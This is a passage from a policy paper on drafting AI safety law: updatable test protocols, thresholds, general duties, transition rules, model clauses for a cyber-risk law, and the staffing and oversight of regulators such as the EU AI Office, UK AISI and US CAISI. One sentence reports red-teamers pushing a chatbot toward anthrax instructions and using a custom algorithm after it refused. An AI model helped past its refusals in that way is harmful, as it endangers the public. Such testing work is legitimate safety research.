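Ohio combines a dynamic reference with a time limit. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements*, a company facing a legal claim, for example after a data breach, can use a suitable cybersecurity programme as an affirmative defence, which defeats the claim if the company proves it. The programme must reasonably conform to the "current version" of a recognised framework. The code's *Reasonable conformance* section lists frameworks from public and private bodies and gives companies one year to adopt each revision.

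For AI tests, the dynamic reference could be "the current version of CY-1, once the regulator has accepted it". A separate clause could end the protection for relying on the previous version: "A developer may rely on the previous version for 60 days after the regulator accepts a new one."

Ohio's full year to adopt a revision would be far too long for AI tests. If a new protocol is useful for 14 months and developers can wait 12 before using it, they need only use it for the last two. The Ohio statute also counts the year from the latest revision when a company relies on several frameworks and two or more change. If AI protocols changed every few months, a developer could argue that each revision reset its deadline, so it never had to catch up. Setting a separate deadline for each protocol avoids this.

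The Ohio protection also lapses only if someone revises the framework, so a body that left a broken test unchanged would preserve the protection indefinitely. An AI act should end the protection when the regulator withdraws a protocol, even if no replacement exists.

### Powers that work in both directions

Thresholds can become too low or too high, so a regulator should have the power to move them in either direction. A suitable clause would be: "The regulator may raise or lower any threshold in this rule, and shall publish its evidence before doing so." The EU's power to amend its compute threshold allows changes in either direction, while the power in the FRONTIER Act allows them in only one.

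SB 1047 shows how drafting can remove this flexibility. Its May 2024 version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As training became more efficient, the law would have reached models that used less compute, without any action by a regulator. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced this provision with a requirement that training cost over $100 million. The agency could still have changed the compute threshold, but not the cost threshold. If computing became cheap enough, training dangerous models could have cost less than $100 million, and only a new act could have extended the law to them.

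A power to tighten or loosen requirements also lets a regulator weaken the law. When the EPA postponed its two-year-old rule on spill plans, it also removed references to climate change, which may narrow the range of disasters that facilities must plan for. An AI act can let the regulator correct requirements that are too strict or too lax and still set a minimum, such as ten attempts at each task, that only the legislature can lower.

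### A duty that outlasts its details

All these mechanisms can fail, so the most important clause is the one that keeps the duty in force when they do: "A developer must assess its model whether or not a listed protocol exists." American workplace law has a general duty of this kind, and a case about tanks showed its limits.

Workers at a General Dynamics plant in Detroit used a solvent to clean oil from the inside of tanks. Its vapour is heavier than air and can displace oxygen in a confined space. OSHA's rule limited average exposure over an eight-hour shift to 1,000 parts per million, and the agency could not prove that the company had exceeded that limit. But several workers became ill after brief exposure. The company's own safety bulletin had warned staff to ventilate enclosed spaces or use no more than a pint.

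An administrative judge held that the specific rule displaced the general duty. In *International Union v. General Dynamics Land Systems Division* (Buckley, 1987), a federal appeals court disagreed. It held that an employer that follows a standard normally satisfies the general duty, but not if it knows the standard will not protect its workers from the hazard. The court sent the case back to establish what General Dynamics knew.

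The old version of CY-1 would raise the same issue. A model might pass the official test, which allows one attempt at each task, but score much higher when its developer tests it with ten. The developer would then know that the official test understates the danger, much as General Dynamics knew about the vapour, and would have to add safeguards.

A developer that never ran the second test could plead ignorance, so a rule based only on actual knowledge would reward careless firms. The Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act* notes that employers can be liable for violations they should have known about. An AI act should apply the same standard to faults in a protocol and require a minimum amount of testing, so that developers cannot avoid learning of those faults.

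Public evidence can help prove what a developer should have known. OSHA cannot enforce an industry standard through the general duty, but Safety+Health's *OSHA's General Duty Clause* says the agency can use one to show that the industry recognised a hazard. An AI regulator could use OpenAI's retraction of SWE-bench Pro in the same way against a developer that still relied on the benchmark.

A general duty also remains in force when a court strikes down the detailed rules. In September 2026, a federal appeals court struck down both the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride and the risk finding behind it, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Recent Federal Developments For October 2026* (2026).

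However, enforcing a general duty can be slow. OSHA cited General Dynamics in November 1983, and the 1987 ruling still did not decide whether the company had broken the law. Leading AI models become obsolete much faster. The general duty is a good safety net, but a regulator that relied on it alone would usually act too late.

### Notice periods and models in progress

Frequent changes are unfair if developers cannot tell which rules apply to them. The notice period before a rule takes effect is part of T, so the act should require long notice only where developers need it.

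Under the FRONTIER Act, a new threshold could not take effect until 180 days after publication, and would apply only to obligations that arose from then on. This is sensible for a rule about who must comply, because companies plan large training runs months ahead. But the same notice would use up six months of a protocol that lasts 14 months. Thirty days should be enough for a new version that mostly changes the tasks. A broken protocol needs no notice period, provided that developers who have already begun a test get fair treatment.

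If the protocol in force on the release date applies to those developers, a change the day before could force them to repeat weeks of work. If the protocol in force when testing starts applies, they could begin tests early to lock in an easier version. A compromise is to accept a test that began under the old protocol if the developer releases the model within 60 days of the change. When the regulator withdraws a protocol because it misses serious dangers, the developer should also have to check for those dangers before release.

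Developers whose models are still in training need less protection from a change in the test protocol, because the models to be tested are not yet finished. But they need more protection from a change in scope, since a company may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars believing the law would not apply.

An AI act could treat models already on the market much as the EPA's spill rule treats existing facilities. The rule gives existing facilities time to prepare their plans, but a facility that opens after the deadline must submit one before it starts operating. The act could require new models to pass the current test before release and give developers 90 days to retest released ones. This would avoid the permanent exemption that the EU gives many older high-risk systems. But developers cannot recall a model whose weights anyone can download, which is a reason to require a wider safety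 margin before such a release.

A developer that tested a model under an official protocol before the regulator replaced it should not face a penalty for that test, unless the developer knew or should have known that the protocol understated the danger. Otherwise developers would have little reason to trust any official test. This protection should cover only past conduct. Once the regulator withdraws the protocol, the developer must retest the model and add any safeguards it needs.

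Ohio lets a firm use compliance as a defence in private claims, but a legislature could protect developers from fines and still let injured people sue. If the act doesn't specify whether compliance is a defence in private claims, a court will have to decide.

### Model clauses for the cyber example

These clauses complete the invented cyber law. They allow one month each for drafting a protocol, public comment and notice, so the update time T is three months. If a method lasts 14 months, a new revision must start at least every 11 months. The clauses require one about every nine months, which leaves a small margin of about two months.

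| Level | Subject | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Duty | Before release, a developer must assess whether a model could give serious help to a cyberattack, and add safeguards if it could. This duty applies whether or not a listed protocol exists. |
| Act | Default | Until the regulator lists a protocol, developers must use the protocol in Schedule 1. |
| Act | Effect of a pass | A developer whose model passes a listed protocol is presumed to have met its duty, unless it knew or should have known that the protocol understated the model's abilities. |
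| Act | Power to update | The regulator may change the list after 30 days of public comment, with 30 days' notice. No other rule-making procedure applies. It may suspend a protocol at once, for up to six months, on evidence that it no longer works. |
| Act | Limits on updating | The regulator may raise or lower any number in the rule, and must publish its evidence. It may not require fewer than ten attempts at each task. |
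| Secondary rule | Minimum effort | A developer must give the model at least ten attempts at each task, with tools as good as any it uses to report the model's abilities. |
| Secondary rule | Review | The regulator must review a protocol within 30 days if its answers leak, a model solves 30 of the 40 tasks, or anyone submits credible evidence of a fault. Developers must report faults they find. |
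| Secondary rule | Expiry | A protocol leaves the list after nine months, unless the regulator publishes evidence that it still works. |
| Secondary rule | Transition | A developer may finish a test that it began under an earlier protocol if it releases the model within 60 days of the change. If the regulator withdraws a protocol as unreliable, developers must also check for the dangers it missed before release, and retest released models within 90 days. |
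| Protocol CY-1 | Test | 40 confidential break-in tasks, none more than three months old when testing starts; threshold, 20 tasks solved. |

Suppose the regulator chooses CY-1 in January and it takes effect at the start of April. In August, someone posts the answers online. The regulator suspends CY-1 within days, and a new version takes effect in November. For about three months, no protocol is listed. Developers must still assess their models with at least ten attempts at each task during that time, and they lose only the presumption that a pass is enough.

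A developer that had nearly finished testing when the answers leaked could still release its model within 60 days. It would first have to check whether the leaked answers had affected the result, for example by testing the model on a few new tasks.

The numbers would need adjusting to each legal system. An ordinary EU delegated act could not meet a T of three months, so the EU legislature would have to create a faster route for protocols or accept a longer T. The clauses also assume that someone can supply 40 sound new tasks whenever a set becomes too old, which may be harder than changing the law.

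### A checklist for judging a draft law

1. How long does it take from choosing a test to putting the rule in force, including notice and outside reviews? Anything over half the life of the test will require overlapping revisions.
2. What must a developer do on the first day if the regulator has written nothing?
3. Can the regulator withdraw a broken test faster than it can adopt a new one?
4. What evidence forces the regulator to make a decision, who can submit it, and by what date must the regulator answer?
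5. If the law contains an expiry date, does it end a protocol or the duty itself?
6. When the law refers to the latest version of a document, who writes that document, and can the regulator reject a change?
7. Does a developer lose the protection of a listed test when the test fails, or only when someone publishes a replacement?
8. Can the regulator both raise and lower each threshold, and is there a minimum that only the legislature can reduce?
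9. Which version applies to a model halfway through testing, and must developers retest models they have already released?
10. Must a developer still act if it knows, or should know, that the official test misses a danger?

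## Staffing and checking the rule-writers

The model clauses for the cyber law give a regulator three months to replace a test protocol. The regulator can meet that deadline only if its staff can recognise a broken test and design a better one. The EU AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) all employ people with these skills, but only the EU office belongs to an institution that can make binding rules for developers.

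### Three public testing bodies

| | EU AI Office | UK AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 140, with 71 in the compliance and safety units | Over 100 technical staff | A small team without a permanent head |
| Annual budget | Part of the Commission's budget | About $80 million | $10 million to $11 million |
| Pay | Commission pay scales | £85,000 to £135,000 for one technical manager's post | Federal pay scales |
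| Access to models | The Commission can demand it | Developers agree to it | Developers agree to it |
| Powers | Enforces the AI Act and prepares the Commission's rules | Tests and advises | Tests and advises |

More than 40 of the AI Office's staff work in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts to the safety and compliance units during 2027, bringing the two units to roughly 111 people. The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The gap is probably wider than the difference between 111 and 160, because the compliance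 unit also deals with other parts of the Act.

Regulators can create posts and then struggle to fill them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, months after applications for the adviser's job had closed. The Commission has since appointed the adviser.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has had more success in hiring. It lists a chief technology officer who led OpenAI's governance team, and a chief scientist and a research director who between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of its experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, and using a custom algorithm when it refused. A regulator needs this skill to judge whether a developer has tried hard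 enough. But AISI cannot order a developer to do anything. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, note that the UK set it up to monitor risks and chose not to regulate the development of advanced models. They propose a flexible, principles-based regulator to fill this gap.

The director of CAISI, which is part of NIST, lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the replacement resigned in July. NIST's director is running CAISI for now. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, give $11 million and a request for $28 million in the next fiscal year, which would still be only about a third of AISI's budget.

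CAISI has also stopped publishing its findings. In June, Senator Budd's office asked the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). In the autumn the administration renamed the centre (now CAISSI), and two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that three senior officials will move to the White House.

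Being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and influence, as some supporters hope, but it would still be a weak basis for binding rules. If a regulator requires safeguards because of a secret test, neither the developer nor a court can easily tell whether politics affected the result.

### One body or two

Putting testers and rule-writers in the same body saves time. A tester who sees a model reproduce leaked answers can propose suspending the protocol that week. If she works for a separate agency, she first has to convince the regulator, which needs its own experts to judge her advice. Few people have these skills, so the two bodies would compete for them.

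The main argument for separation is that developers cooperate more freely with a body that cannot punish them. Aviation offers some support for this. Since 1976, American pilots have sent confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA. The FAA can suspend pilots' licences, and it concluded that the scheme would work better if another body ran it. AISI and CAISI both depend on this kind of cooperation. If either could impose fines, a developer might stop disclosing that a particular tool makes its model much better at hacking.

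CAISI's other goals are a further reason for caution. NIST (2026) lists the adoption of AI across the American economy and of American AI abroad among the centre's focus areas. A regulator with those goals would have a reason to be lenient with American developers. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

Whether to merge testing and compliance units depends mostly on whether the law gives testers access to models. Where access is voluntary, testers could lose most of what they know after a merger. The EU can demand access, so it loses less by keeping its safety and compliance units in one office. It still loses something, because the law can't easily make a company's engineers share the best way to test a model.

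American legislators have proposed both designs. Under the June 2026 draft, developers would have reported incidents to CAISI, which would also have licensed the private verifiers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act gives both jobs to its new Under Secretary and never mentions CAISI. A separate bill would put CAISI into law under a different Under Secretary (House Science Committee, 2026). A House committee advanced that bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If Congress passed both bills, the testers and the rule-writer would work in the same department under different bosses, and the FRONTIER Act would not require the rule-writer to consult the testers.

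A law that separates the testing body from the regulator should require the testing body to tell the regulator and the public when a protocol stops working. The testing body would not have to disclose whose model revealed the fault. The notice would start the 30-day review in the model clauses.

### An Under Secretary without a budget

Critics of the FRONTIER Act object that it gives a new office many duties and few means of carrying them out, and the text supports this objection. The bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives creates the post in one line of its definitions and has no clause that sets up an office, authorises spending or allows higher pay for technical experts. The office must charge large developers fees, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them. The June draft had authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years and let it pay experts above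 the ordinary federal scale.

The workload would be heavy. Suppose ten developers count as large and five of those as very large. The office would normally have to review 40 summaries a year on the risks from developers' internal use of their models, and it would receive at least ten assessments from verifiers. It would also have to handle incident reports and licence applications, and write three sets of rules in its first six months.

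The office could still operate without money from the bill, because Congress funds agencies through separate spending acts and the Secretary of Commerce could lend it staff. The bill also provides for panels of experts to advise on licences. But ordinary funding is slow. In June 2026, NIST's budget officials were already turning to the fiscal year that starts in October 2027, so money requested then would arrive about 16 months later, long after the deadlines for the first rules. The objection is therefore strongest for the first year, when the office would have most of its rules to write.

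Even with more money, the office could not insist on testing a model itself. The bill would give verifiers access to a developer's systems and staff, but the Under Secretary would get only reports and the materials behind them. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, argues that government must do the independent checking at first because no private market for it exists yet. The government would struggle to do that under this bill.

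The Secretary can appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, which other under secretaries of commerce need. This makes appointment quicker, which helps with the deadlines, but it removes a check on who gets the job.

A better bill would authorise a fixed sum, allow higher pay for technical staff, give them access to models and let fees cover all of the office's work. Fees already fund Britain's financial regulators. A few companies would pay most of the office's fees, but they could not choose a cheaper or more lenient regulator, as they could if private verifiers did the work.

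### How firms influence the detail

Companies hold many of the seats on committees that write technical rules. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 members of JTC 21, the committee writing the AI Act's standards, came from companies or consultancies, and about 9% came from civil society. These figures don't measure how much influence each group has over the standards.

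Better evidence of influence comes from American rulemaking. Jason and Susan Yackee studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business wanted, but found no such effect for other groups. Businesses may have put pressure on the agencies, or they may have sent more useful information. Both are likely in AI regulation, because a developer knows things about its model that nobody else can check.

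Staff also move between regulators and AI developers. Some of AISI's leaders came from the companies whose models it tests, and the AI Office's safety unit hired from Google. An official who hopes to work for a developer may avoid annoying it, but may also want to impress it by doing the job well. Ed deHaan and colleagues tested this on 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. On the whole, those who later joined private law firms had been tougher enforcers, although part of the sample showed some signs of leniency. Writing rules is different from bringing cases, because an official can weaken a numerical requirement in a protocol without anyone losing in court.

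ARI concludes that companies that might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them. It points out that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments in the past two years. But it accepts that much of the expertise is inside those companies and should inform the rules.

Rules written without that expertise may be unworkable. If an official test protocol set a token limit as low as Epoch AI's original limit for FrontierMath, models would look safer than they were, and their developers would probably be the first to notice. Firms can also expose bad tests that suit their competitors, as Dyson did with the EU's vacuum cleaner tests.

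Developers should supply evidence but have no vote on the rules. The regulator should take their technical advice in writing and publish what each company asked for and what changed as a result. If a developer wants a test made easier, it should provide results that the regulator's staff can reproduce.

### What each check costs in time

Officials who can change a protocol in weeks have a lot of power. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, an article published by GovAI, argues that governments should give supervisors wide discretion only where no other approach would work. It considers frontier AI such a case, but acknowledges that supervisors sometimes face little oversight. The table gives rough estimates of how long each check would delay a new protocol, based mainly on the European and American cases described earlier.

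| Check | Added delay | Error it mainly prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | 1 to 3 months, plus time to answer comments | Faulty or unworkable tests |
| Published reasons | Days or weeks | Changes that the evidence does not support |
| Legislative veto | 2 to 3 months | Political choices presented as technical ones |
| Audit office | None | Neglected reviews and missed deadlines |
| Court review | None unless a court suspends the rule, but often months of defensive preparation | Rules that exceed the regulator's powers |
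| Conflict-of-interest rules | None for each rule, but weeks or months for some hires | Leniency towards a past or future employer |

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how long the rule will last. Suppose a month of delay does as much harm as a month under a seriously faulty rule. A check that takes d months and catches such a fault in a share q of rules is worth having if

q × m > d

where m is the number of months a faulty rule would otherwise stay in force. A protocol in the cyber law expires after nine months, so a two-month veto would have to catch a serious fault in more than 22% of protocols. For a compute threshold that lasts ten years, the figure is under 2%.

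Legislators would almost certainly miss a badly built test. The European Parliament and the Council rarely object to delegated acts, and few of their members could spot the flaws in a hacking task. The threat of a veto may discourage some bad rules, but that is a better reason to keep the veto for thresholds and new risk domains than to apply it to tests. Adding a two-month veto period would also raise the cyber law's adoption time from three months to five, so a test that stayed useful for only five months would be out of date on the day it took effect. In the United States, Congress has been unable to veto a rule alone since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling. It must pass a resolution and either get the president's signature or override the president's veto.

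A month of consultation needs to catch a serious fault in only 11% of protocols to be worthwhile. That is plausible, since OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. To keep the tasks secret, the regulator could publish only the procedure for comment and show the tasks to a few vetted reviewers who don't work for a developer.

Publishing reasons and conducting audits take little enough effort to apply to everything. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit would cover the market for verifiers and their independence, but not the Under Secretary's own work. An auditor should also report how long each protocol took to adopt and how long it stayed in use after evidence of a fault appeared. GAO produced similar figures for workplace standards, but only four decades after OSHA adopted its first exposure limits.

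Court review is harder to design, because the fear of losing can slow a regulator more than a lawsuit does. The FRONTIER Act's rules for emergency orders offer a partial solution. A developer can request a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. Except on constitutional claims, courts can intervene only after a final order. One court in Washington must then set a timetable within ten days, and the order stays in force unless that court suspends it. Applying these rules to protocols would let developers challenge a bad test quickly without letting them block every new test by suing.

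Strict conflict-of-interest rules could deprive the government of the expertise they are meant to protect. The FRONTIER Act sets such rules for verifiers but adds none for the Under Secretary's staff, though general federal law already bars officials from matters that affect their own finances. A ban on hiring recent employees of AI companies would exclude many of the people best able to design tests. Requiring recruits to sell their shares and stay out of decisions about a former employer for two years would be better. Officials who leave should also wait before joining a developer they regulated. The government may have to pay them during that wait to attract good candidates.
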